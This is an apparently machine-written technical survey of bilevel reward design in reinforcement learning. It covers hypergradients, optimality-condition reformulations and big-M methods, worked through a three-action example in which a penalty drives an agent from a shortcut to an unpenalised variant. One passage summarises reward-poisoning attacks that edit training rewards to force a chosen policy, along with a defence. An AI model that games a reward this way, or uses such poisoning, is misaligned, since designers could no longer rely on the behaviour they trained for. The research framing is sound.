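# Solving bilevel reward design: single-level reformulations, hypergradients and the errors of an approximate inner agent

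## Reward design as one optimisation problem inside another

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A designer chooses the reward, which usually expresses only part of what they want, and judges the choice by watching what the trained agent does. Reward design is the problem of choosing a reward that leads the agent to behave as the designer wants. It is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. The designer searches over rewards, and for each candidate reward the agent searches over ways of behaving.

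The nesting makes the problem hard. The designer controls the reward but not the behaviour, so a change that looks like an obvious improvement, such as a bigger fine for something unwanted, can lead the agent to do something worse.

### Policies, returns and shaping

The usual model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected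 return.

Now let the reward depend on a parameter $x$ that the designer sets. It may be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. Write the reward as $r_x$ and the agent's expected return as

$$J(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Designers usually build $r_x$ by adding a term to a reward for the task. The term can be a shaping reward, which gives the agent a hint about how to do the task, or a penalty, which subtracts reward for something the designer dislikes.

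Adding the discounted difference of a fixed function of the state, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats this "potential-based" shaping as the classical safe case, and lists bilevel shaping separately, as part of one of twelve families of methods. Potential-based terms may speed up learning, but an agent that optimises perfectly behaves the same way under every choice of $\Phi$, so the designer has nothing to optimise. The interesting cases are those where the added term changes what the agent ends up doing, which is normally the purpose of a penalty.

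### The designer's problem

The designer has a separate measure of the agent's behaviour, the outer objective $f(x,\pi)$. The bilevel problem is

$$\max_{x\in X}\; f(x,\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(x,\pi').$$

A policy that satisfies the constraint is a best response to $x$. If each $x$ has exactly one best response $\pi^*(x)$, it can go straight into the outer objective, and what remains is a function of $x$ alone, $F(x)=f(x,\pi^*(x))$, the hyper-objective. (Most papers minimise a loss instead, which only flips the sign of $f$.)

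Giving the agent $f$ as its reward would often work if the agent were perfect and the designer could choose any reward. But the designer may be able to adjust only a few parameters, such as the weight on an existing term or a penalty that depends on what a sensor can detect. Or the agent may be too limited to do well when given $f$, in which case a different reward can serve the designer better. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that standard practice uses a single reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it. The bilevel formulation uses a separate function for each purpose. It assumes that the designer can write down $f$. Sorg makes the same assumption explicitly, setting aside the separate difficulty that people often do not know their own preferences until they see an agent violate them.

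Three instances show how much ground the formula covers.

The simplest is weighting a shaping reward that somebody has already supplied. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from the observation that people are bad at turning knowledge into numbers. Someone training an agent for the video game Doom has to put a value on picking up objects, on shooting, on losing health and on losing ammunition, and no manual gives the right values. So they keep the supplied shaping reward $h$ and let the designer's problem choose a weight $z_x$ for every state and action:

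$$r_x(s,a)=r(s,a)+z_x(s,a)\,h(s,a),\qquad f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent trains on the true reward plus a weighted shaping reward, while the outer objective counts only the true reward. In the paper's version of cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the true reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise, which gives an untrained agent almost no guidance. The shaping reward adds 0.1 whenever the push on the cart and the tilt of the pole have the same sign. A weight of zero removes a harmful shaping reward, and a negative weight reverses it. In some tests, the learned weights turned a harmful shaping reward into a useful one.

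Pricing a forbidden action looks even simpler. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 where the agent does the forbidden thing and 0 elsewhere, let $x\ge 0$ be the price, and let $u(s,a)$ be what the designer thinks each action is worth:

$$r_x(s,a)=r(s,a)-x\,c(s,a),\qquad f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

There is one knob, and intuition has a firm opinion about which way to turn it. The example further down shows the intuition failing.

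Learning a reward from human preferences is a stranger case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two segments of behaviour, $d_0$ and $d_1$, and mark the one they prefer. A reward model then has to predict those labels. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, write this as a bilevel problem whose outer objective is the log-likelihood of the labels:

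$$f(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d_0,d_1\sim\pi}\big[\,l_0\log P_x(d_0\succ d_1)+l_1\log P_x(d_1\succ d_0)\,\big],\qquad P_x(d_0\succ d_1)=\frac{e^{R_x(d_0)}}{e^{R_x(d_0)}+e^{R_x(d_1)}}.$$

Here $R_x(d)$ is the sum of the learned rewards along a segment, and $l_0$ and $l_1$ record which segment the person chose. The formula for $P_x$ is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The problem is bilevel because the segments are drawn from the agent's own policy ($d_0,d_1\sim\pi$), which depends on the reward. With a fixed data set, there would be no inner problem, and the task would be an ordinary fit of a model to labels. In the bilevel version, $x$ affects both the predicted labels and which segments people get to compare.

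In this instance, $f$ measures the quality of predictions rather than the agent's behaviour. A reward that led the agent into situations where the labels are easy to predict would therefore do well on this objective, even if nobody liked what the agent did.

### From Stackelberg to bilevel reinforcement learning

The structure is much older than reinforcement learning. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, commits to an output and a second firm, the follower, then picks its own. The leader works out the follower's best response to every possible output, substitutes it into its own profit function, and optimises the result, which is the hyper-objective. Commitment matters because the leader would want to revise its output after the follower had moved, if it could. Reward design follows the same order, with the reward fixed before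 training begins. Many papers still use Stackelberg's terms, calling the designer the leader and the agent the follower, or speak of an upper and a lower level.

The reward version came out of a question about evolution. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which built-in rewards would serve an animal best if what counts in the end is its fitness. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that maximises the expected fitness of an agent that learns from it, averaged over a range of environments. In one experiment the agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions by brute force. Every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone carried a penalty for being thirsty, which is what one would guess. Less obviously, the benefit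 peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and held only in a narrow range around it. Other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time and still produced less fitness, because they made not being thirsty too attractive. (The agent in this experiment was still learning throughout its life, so some of the effect may belong to the learning and not to the reward.)

A follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described the whole thing as two nested searches, one for a good reward and one, within the agent's lifetime, for good behaviour under it. The outer search was still brute force, over 54,000 reward functions in one experiment. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced it with a gradient. Their paper is about a designer building an autonomous agent, not about evolution, and Sorg's dissertation keeps to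 that setting. In the dissertation's notation the problem is

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R}\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big],$$

where $G(R)$ is the agent running on reward $R$, $M$ is the environment, $h$ is the history that the two produce together and $U$ is the designer's own score for that history.

Unlike the bilevel problem above, Sorg's formula has no inner argmax. $G$ is the agent the designer actually has, with its limited planning and its mistakes, whereas the bilevel formulation assumes a perfect optimiser. Real agents violate this assumption, but it allows much more mathematical analysis, because an optimal policy satisfies equations that the output of a training run generally does not. Hu and colleagues formulated reward shaping as an explicit bilevel problem in 2020, and by 2024 Shen and colleagues could treat "bilevel reinforcement learning" as a general class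 that covers shaping, preference learning and games between a leader and a follower. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds contract design and synthetic data generation to the list. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) returns partway to Sorg's approach by defining the designer's objective through the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns, partly because the standard analysis fails when an agent has several best responses.

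### Three actions and one penalty

A very small case of the pricing problem shows most of what can go wrong. There is one state and the agent acts once, so its return is the reward for the action it takes. The agent has three actions. The intended action does the job. The shortcut collects reward without doing the job, so the designer has attached a penalty $x$ to it, from 0 to 3. The third action is a variant of the shortcut that earns slightly less reward but isn't penalised, perhaps because the detector that triggers the penalty responds only to the shortcut. The designer likes the variant least of the three.

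| Action | Agent's reward $r_x$ | Designer's value $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2 − x | 0 |
| Unpenalised variant | 1.5 | −1 |

The outer objective is therefore $f(\pi)=\pi(\text{intended})-\pi(\text{variant})$.

An agent that optimises exactly never takes the intended action, since the variant always pays 1.5 against 1. What is left is a comparison between $2-x$ and 1.5. Below $x=0.5$ the shortcut pays more and the agent takes it; above 0.5 it takes the variant. So the hyper-objective is a step down:

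$$F(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<0.5\\ -1 & \text{if } x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

At exactly 0.5 the two actions tie, and the designer's result depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

The designer's best choice is any penalty too small to change the agent's behaviour, including zero. A larger penalty makes the outcome worse. With a penalty of 3, for example, the agent gives up the shortcut but does not take the intended action. A designer who compared only those two actions could easily miss this. The intended action beats the shortcut as soon as $1>2-x$, so any penalty above 1 would seem to be enough.

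Sorg's dissertation gives a more everyday example, in which a designer rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing. The car then drives on the shoulder because the designer set no penalty for doing so.

No value of $x$ gets the designer the full value of 1, because the set of available rewards is too limited. Adding a second penalty $y$ on the variant would make the intended action optimal whenever $x$ is above 1 and $y$ is above 0.5. An optimiser that controls only $x$ cannot find this solution, though a correct one will at least show that raising $x$ does harm.

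### The gradient the designer needs

Suppose the designer tries to solve the example in the most direct way, by gradient ascent on $f$ in $x$ and $\pi$ together, as if both were free variables. The penalty does not appear in $f$, so $x$ keeps its initial value, while the policy moves towards the intended action and the procedure converges on $f=1$, a perfect score. But when the designer trains a real agent with that $x$, the score is 0 or −1, because nothing in the calculation tied the policy to the reward. The procedure finds the policy the designer already knew they wanted, but does not show which reward would produce it.

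Alternating between training the agent and improving $f$ over $x$ with the policy frozen does not fix this. In the three-action example, $x$ still never changes, because the penalty does not affect $f$ when the policy is frozen. In the preference-learning problem, $x$ does change, because adjusting the reward model can improve its predictions of the existing labels, but each update still leaves out how the new reward will change the next batch of comparisons.

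What the designer needs is the slope of the hyper-objective, the hypergradient. The chain rule gives it in two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \pi^*}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}}_{\text{effect through the agent}},$$

with both partial derivatives of $f$ taken at $\pi=\pi^*(x)$. The matrix $\partial\pi^*/\partial x$ is the response Jacobian, and it records how each action probability in the agent's best response shifts as the reward changes. Sorg and colleagues already split their gradient along this line, into the change in the designer's return with the policy and the change in the policy with the reward. The first piece was standard; the second was the difficult one, and it still is.

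*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) calls the indirect part the influence term. In the paper's main setting the designer adjusts the environment rather than the reward, but the same reasoning applies to both. For each action, the term multiplies two numbers: how much better the action is for the designer than the agent's average behaviour, and how fast the action's value to the agent rises with $x$. A change in $x$ therefore helps the designer to the extent that it makes the actions the designer prefers more attractive to the agent.

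For the exact agent in the three-action example, however, even the correct gradient doesn't help. The direct effect is zero, and the best response doesn't change with $x$ except at $x=0.5$, where it jumps and has no derivative. The hypergradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, so it doesn't show a designer who starts at $x=2$, with an outcome of −1, that there is a better outcome at the other end of the range.

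The common remedy is entropy regularisation, which pays the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. With a temperature $\tau>0$ as the weight on that bonus, the agent maximises

$$J_\tau(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r_x(s_t,a_t)-\tau\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The bonus makes the optimal policy unique, as Shen and colleagues prove for policies stored as a table of probabilities. It also gives the policy an explicit form, $\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau\big)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best regularised return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the best available from $s$ onwards. This is a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions exponentially more. Its probabilities change smoothly with $x$ when the reward does, so the response Jacobian exists. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation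 for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats uniqueness as essential to the whole bilevel problem, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses an entropy-regularised agent in the inner problem.

With a single decision, $Q$ is just the reward, and the hyper-objective of the example becomes

$$F_\tau(x)=\frac{e^{1/\tau}-e^{1.5/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+e^{(2-x)/\tau}+e^{1.5/\tau}}.$$

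The numerator is negative and does not involve $x$, while the denominator shrinks as $x$ grows. So $F_\tau$ falls steadily as the penalty rises, at every temperature, and a designer who starts at $x=2$ now has a slope that leads back to zero. These are the values at $\tau=0.25$:

| Penalty x | Exact agent: designer's value | P(intended) | P(shortcut) | P(variant) | Softmax agent: designer's value |
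|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | between −1 and 0 (tie) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.68 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.76 |

The softmax agent gives the designer's objective a slope, but it behaves differently from the exact agent. At $x=0$ it takes the variant about one time in eight, so the designer gets −0.10 instead of the 0 the exact agent would have given. At $x=3$ the designer does better than with the exact agent, but only because the softmax agent sometimes performs the intended action by accident. The distortion is harmless here, since zero is the best penalty with either agent. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, however, solving the regularised problem generally gave suboptimal solutions to the original one. Their algorithm therefore lowers $\tau$ gradually towards zero. They prove that,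 if the agent can start in any state and every policy keeps visiting all states, the softmax policy then converges to the unregularised agent's best response with the most entropy. In the example at $x=0.5$, that response splits evenly between the shortcut and the variant and is worth −0.5 to the designer.

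## Replacing the agent by its optimality conditions

Maximizing the outer objective over $x$ and the policy together failed on the three-action example because nothing required the policy to be a best response to the reward. The oldest remedy is to add equations and inequalities that hold exactly when it is one. These constraints replace the inner problem, which leaves the designer with a single-level reformulation that has more variables but only one objective. The reformulation is equivalent to the original problem when the agent's policy fits in a table of states and actions, but it can fail badly and without warning when the policy is a neural network.

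### The agent's problem as a linear programme

The expected return is a complicated function of the policy, since the chance of being in a state depends on every earlier choice that leads there. It becomes linear if the agent chooses how often to visit things instead of how to act. Let

$$\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_t=s,\,a_t=a]\Big]$$

be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum, $J=\sum_{s,a} r_x(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$.

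The agent can't pick these numbers freely, because every visit to a state has to come from somewhere. Writing $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a} r_x(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a\mu(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\;\;\text{for every } s'.$$

The constraint, called flow balance, requires visits to $s'$ to equal starts in $s'$ plus discounted arrivals. Any $\mu$ that satisfies it is generated by the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$, which can choose any action in states the agent never visits. Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme. Because $x$ appears only in the objective, a new reward can change which $\mu$ is optimal but not which are feasible. Reward design therefore avoids some of the difficulties described below.

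### Three conditions for a best response

To derive the KKT conditions, attach a multiplier $V(s)$ to each flow-balance equation and a multiplier $\nu(s,a)\ge 0$ to each constraint $\mu(s,a)\ge 0$. The Lagrangian is

$$L=\sum_{s,a}r_x\,\mu+\sum_{s'}V(s')\Big[\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)-\sum_a\mu(s',a)\Big]+\sum_{s,a}\nu\,\mu .$$

At an optimum its derivative with respect to each $\mu(s,a)$ is zero, which gives

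$$\nu(s,a)=V(s)-r_x(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

These multipliers have a concrete meaning. $V(s)$ is the best return available from $s$, and $\nu(s,a)$ is what the agent loses by taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. (For states that the agent never reaches, $V$ may be larger than that.) Since $\nu$ can't be negative, the full set of conditions is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{flow balance, with } \mu\ge 0,\\
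&V(s)\;\ge\; r_x(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s') &&\text{(Bellman inequality)},\\
&\mu(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)=0 &&\text{(complementary slackness)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Complementary slackness restricts the agent to actions that lose nothing.

A short calculation shows why the conditions suffice. Multiply the formula for $\nu$ by $\mu$ and add up over all states and actions. Flow balance collapses the terms in $V$, leaving

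$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)=\sum_s\rho(s)V(s)-\sum_{s,a}r_x(s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

The Bellman inequality makes the left side non-negative for every policy, so no policy's return can exceed $\sum\rho V$. Complementary slackness makes the left side zero for this agent's policy, so its return equals $\sum\rho V$.

In the three-action example there is one state and one step, so $\mu$ is just the policy. The conditions read

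$$V\ge 1,\quad V\ge 2-x,\quad V\ge 1.5,$$
$$\pi(\text{intended})(V-1)=0,\quad \pi(\text{shortcut})(V-2+x)=0,\quad \pi(\text{variant})(V-1.5)=0.$$

Because $V$ is at least 1.5, the product for the intended action forces $\pi(\text{intended})=0$. This correctly makes the perfect score of 1 from joint gradient ascent infeasible.

In general, the substitution is exact when the inner problem is convex and satisfies a regularity condition. Convexity ensures that every policy satisfying the optimality conditions is optimal, and regularity ensures that every optimal policy satisfies them. The usual regularity condition is Slater's, which requires a point that satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Without it, an optimum can have no multipliers. For example, minimising $y$ subject to $y^2\le 0$ has only one feasible point, $y=0$, which is therefore optimal, but the stationarity equation $1+2y\nu=0$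 reduces to $1=0$ there, so no $\nu$ solves it. The tabular agent's constraints are linear, so its problem needs no regularity condition.

### Corners and plateaus

With the conditions in place of "the agent is optimal", the designer solves

$$\max_{x,\,\mu,\,V}\;\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to the three conditions above.}$$

This is a mathematical programme with complementarity constraints (MPCC), which require at least one of $\mu(s,a)$ and $\nu(s,a)$ to be zero for each $(s,a)$. When several policies are optimal for the agent, the solution uses the one that is best for the designer, which is called the optimistic convention. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that a solution exists under mild conditions, namely that the objectives are continuous, the designer's choices form a compact set, and the agent's feasible set is compact and does not depend on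 $x$. The MPCC has the same global solutions as the bilevel problem, as *Bilevel Transformations* (2023) notes, but the local solutions need more care.

In the three-action example, the feasible set is a path of three straight segments. Two are the flat stretches of the hyper-objective, and the third joins them at $x=0.5$, where the policy can be any mixture of the shortcut and the variant. A local solver that starts at $x=2$ gets stuck there because the objective is flat, which is also why the hypergradient was no help. Rewriting the constraints cannot remove this plateau.

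Other difficulties come from the rewriting itself. Nonlinear solvers rely on constraint qualifications, which guarantee that a solution has multipliers. The standard one, the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, requires a direction in which all the binding inequalities become strictly slack at once. Consider a pair with $\mu=0$ and $\nu>0$, whose complementarity constraint is written as $\mu\nu\le 0$. Making $\mu\ge 0$ slack requires raising $\mu$, but that also raises the product, which would have to fall for its own constraint to become slack. If both are zero, the product has zero gradient and doesn't fall to first order in any direction. The condition therefore fails at every feasible point, as Ye (2019) recalls in *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization*. Researchers therefore use weaker stationarity conditions, which in increasing order of strength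 are called weak, Clarke, Mordukhovich and strong. Assuming that the agent breaks ties against the designer does not restore regularity either. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) studies this case and proves that the second-order sufficient condition, the usual curvature test for a strict local solution, fails at every KKT point of its reformulation.

Reward design needs fewer assumptions here than bilevel problems in general. Ye considers the case where the inner constraints don't depend on $x$. Optimality can then be expressed without multipliers, by requiring that no feasible move away from $\mu$ raises the reward. If the inner gradient is also linear and the feasible set is a polytope, every local solution satisfies the Mordukhovich condition with no further assumption. The tabular agent meets these conditions if $r_x$ is linear in $x$, as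 it is when $x$ is a price or a set of weights.

Stephan Dempe and Joydeep Dutta found that a point can be a local solution of the MPCC without being a local solution of the bilevel problem, even when the inner problem is convex. This can happen when the inner problem has more than one valid set of multipliers. Suppose that the agent maximizes $y$ subject to $y\le x$ and $y\le -x$, so that $y=-|x|$, and that the designer maximizes $x$ subject to $x\le 1$. The two constraints have nonnegative multipliers $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ that add up to 1. They are $(1,0)$ for negative $x$ and $(0,1)$ for positive $x$, and at $x=0$ any split is valid. At $x=0$ with the split $(1,0)$, all nearby points have $\nu_1>0$, so complementary slackness requires $y=x$. Together with $y\le -x$, this allows only $x\le 0$. The point is therefore a local solution of the MPCC, and a local solver can stop there, although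 the designer could do better by raising $x$ and switching the multipliers to $(0,1)$. Ye calls this "very bad news", since local solutions are usually the best one can hope to compute for a nonconvex problem. *Optimality conditions for bilevel programs via Moreau envelope reformulation* (2023) gives it as a reason to avoid the complementarity form when multipliers are not unique.

In that example, $x$ changes the agent's constraints. The trap does not arise when a designer changes only the reward of a tabular agent, even if $V$ is not unique. In a linear programme, every optimal set of multipliers is compatible with every optimal policy, so the solver can follow the agent's response by small adjustments whatever its current $V$. The trap can arise if the designer also changes the environment or limits how often the agent may visit a state.

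### Binary switches and the constant M

To avoid stopping on a plateau, the designer can turn each complementarity constraint into a yes-or-no decision. Give every state and action a binary variable $z(s,a)$ and require

$$\mu(s,a)\le M_p\,z(s,a),\qquad \nu(s,a)\le M_d\,\big(1-z(s,a)\big),\qquad z(s,a)\in\{0,1\},$$

where $M_p$ and $M_d$ are constants large enough never to get in the way. With $z=1$ the agent may take the action but the action must lose nothing. With $z=0$ the action may be a bad one and the agent must not take it. If $u$ does not depend on $x$ and $r_x$ is linear in it, everything else is linear too. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, and commercial software can solve it to a proven global optimum.

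The search over the switches can take exponential time, and this is probably unavoidable. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, recounts a short argument that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when they are entirely linear. Suppose the agent maximises $y$ subject to $y\le x$ and $y\le 1-x$, so that $y=\min(x,1-x)$, and the designer requires $y=0$. Then $x$ must be 0 or 1. A linear bilevel problem can therefore force any number of variables to be binary, and so can express any binary linear programme. Even checking whether a given point is locally optimal is NP-hard. Buchheim also proves that the decision version lies in NP, so every yes answer has a certificate that is quick to check. The certificate is an optimal basis of the inner problem, which records which of the agent's variables may be non-zero. For a tabular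 agent, this means one action for each state, and once these actions are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear programme.

Choosing $M$ is the method's main weakness in practice. The constants must be at least as large as the quantities they bound, but the multipliers of a general inner problem have no obvious bound, so people often guess. *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) warns power-systems researchers, who use this method far more than any other, that the usual way of picking the values can give wrong answers.

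*On Big-M Reformulations of Bilevel Linear Programs* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The agent maximises $2y$ subject to $2y\le x$ and $y\le 1-x$, and the designer requires $y=0$, so again $x$ is 0 or 1. Stationarity requires twice the multiplier on the first constraint plus the multiplier on the second to equal 2. The multipliers are therefore 1 and 0 at $x=0$, and 0 and 2 at $x=1$. Setting $M=1$ excludes $x=1$, because the second multiplier exceeds $M$ there. With many such variables, only the all-zero solution remains feasible, so the solver returns it for every outer objective and certifies it as optimal, although this is guaranteed only for the truncated problem.

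Checking afterwards whether all zeros is really the best solution means solving the original binary problem again. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that this check is coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Deciding whether the answer is even approximately optimal is also hard. *There's No Free Lunch* (Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that it is coNP-complete to decide beforehand whether a given $M$ keeps every corner of the inner problem's set of multipliers, and that checking only the multipliers that are optimal for some $x$ is as hard as solving the bilevel problem.

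They concluded that there was no hope of efficiently computing a correct $M$ either. Buchheim points out that this doesn't follow, because a value can be easy to construct even if an arbitrary value is hard to check. He gives a polynomial-time construction, but the resulting bounds are very large because they come from determinants and contain factorials, and 20! alone is above $10^{18}$. Too large an $M$ also breaks the method. A solver typically accepts a binary variable within about $10^{-6}$ of an integer, so with $M=10^9$ a switch that counts as off can still let through a value of 1,000. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) mentions that big-M constants commonly lead to such numerically badly posed problems.

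Kleinert and colleagues advise looking for problem-specific bounds, and reward design has good ones. No discounted visit count exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $M_p$ can take that value. If all rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, no action can lose more than $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, so $M_d$ can take that value. With rewards spanning one unit and $\gamma=0.99$, both constants are 100. Constants of this size cause no numerical trouble, but they do slow the search. The solver begins by letting the switches take fractional values, and when $M=100$ a switch at 0.99 still permits a loss of 1. These early relaxations therefore give little information about which actions the agent will take.

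In the three-action example the rewards range from −1 to 2, so $M_d=3$ is safe, and 2.5 is the smallest value that keeps every penalty from 0 to 3 feasible. Suppose the designer guesses $M_d=0.5$. At $x=0$ the intended action loses the agent $2-1=1$, which is more than 0.5, so the constraint rules out the zero penalty. It also rules out every other $x$ below 0.5 and every $x$ above 1, where the shortcut loses more than 0.5. The solver returns $x=0.5$ and reports a value of 0. This equals the true optimum, but the outcome at $x=0.5$ depends on how the agent breaks the tie, unlike the outcome at $x=0$.

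### Choosing a reward when the behaviour is known

The complementarity constraints are hard only because the designer doesn't know in advance which term in each pair is zero. Choosing the agent's policy beforehand settles this and turns the binary switches into constants. The designer then has to find a reward that makes the chosen policy optimal, subject to the Bellman inequalities, which are linear. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear programme for this task, with a limit on the incentives that the designer can offer.

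Research on attacks uses the same mathematics. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider an attacker who edits the rewards in a training set so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing, while changing the data as little as possible. As stated, this is a bilevel problem. Because the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ is fixed, they can replace the agent's optimisation by

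$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q\big(s',\pi^\dagger(s')\big),\qquad Q\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big)\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\;\;\text{for } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the rewards and transitions that the agent estimates from the data. The margin $\varepsilon$ rules out ties. The problem is now convex and always has a solution, so some set of edits can teach this agent any policy at all. In one experiment an agent moves between two states and earns 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. The attacker wants it to move every time, by a margin of 1. With Euclidean distance as the cost, the cheapest edit swaps the two rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) exploits the same convexity for the other side: the optimal attack is unique, so its KKT conditions describe precisely what a poisoned reward looks like.

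Designers can seldom specify a whole policy, but they know what they value or want to forbid, and many policies would satisfy them. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) shows that the problem is then NP-hard, by a reduction from knapsack. The agent can take or leave each of a series of items. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the designer the item's value. The designer has a limited budget for compensating the agent, so choosing the incentives amounts to choosing which items to pack.

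They solve the problem with the binary switches described above and take the constants from bounds on the rewards. The test case is a child who walks home from school and would rather stay in the park. The parents can offer a few treats, usually enough to get the child home after a stop in the park but not enough to prevent the stop. Instances with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, and instances with 20 states took four to seven minutes. With five actions in each state, that is still far faster than trying all $5^{20}$ policies, roughly 95 trillion. But the running time appeared to grow exponentially, so better hardware would allow only a few more states.

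Forbidding actions, the task closest to the three-action example, is also hard. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to a reward that ensures no near-optimal policy takes a forbidden action. Even getting within a factor of nearly $\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$ of the smallest change is NP-hard, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The problem is again hard because there are exponentially many acceptable policies. When actions don't influence future states, however, the designer can treat each state separately and there is an explicit solution, which cuts the rewards of unwanted actions down to a threshold and raises the reward of the best permitted action just above it. If the designer in the three-action example could adjust all three rewards, this rule would lower the shortcut's reward from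 2 to about 1.5, raise the intended action's from 1 to just over 1.5, and leave the variant's almost unchanged. The agent would then take the intended action, which it doesn't do for any value of $x$.

Restricting the reward can also make a tractable problem hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses linear programming to find a reward that ranks a set of good policies above the bad ones, or to show that none exists. If the reward can take only finitely many values, deciding whether any reward produces a given list of rankings becomes NP-hard.

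### When a zero gradient is not enough

None of this applies directly to a neural-network agent. There is no useful linear programme for its weights $\theta$, and the only available optimality condition is a zero gradient, $\nabla_\theta J(x,\pi_\theta)=0$. The return is not concave in the weights, so this condition can also hold at policies that are far from optimal.

Economists met the problem in the 1970s. In principal-agent theory an employer designs a contract and a worker responds with a level of effort, and it was common to replace the worker's choice by its first-order condition. James Mirrlees showed that this "first-order approach" can give the wrong contract, in a paper he wrote in 1975 and published in 1999. His example is pure arithmetic. The agent picks $y$ to maximise

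$$x\,e^{-(y+1)^2}+e^{-(y-1)^2},$$

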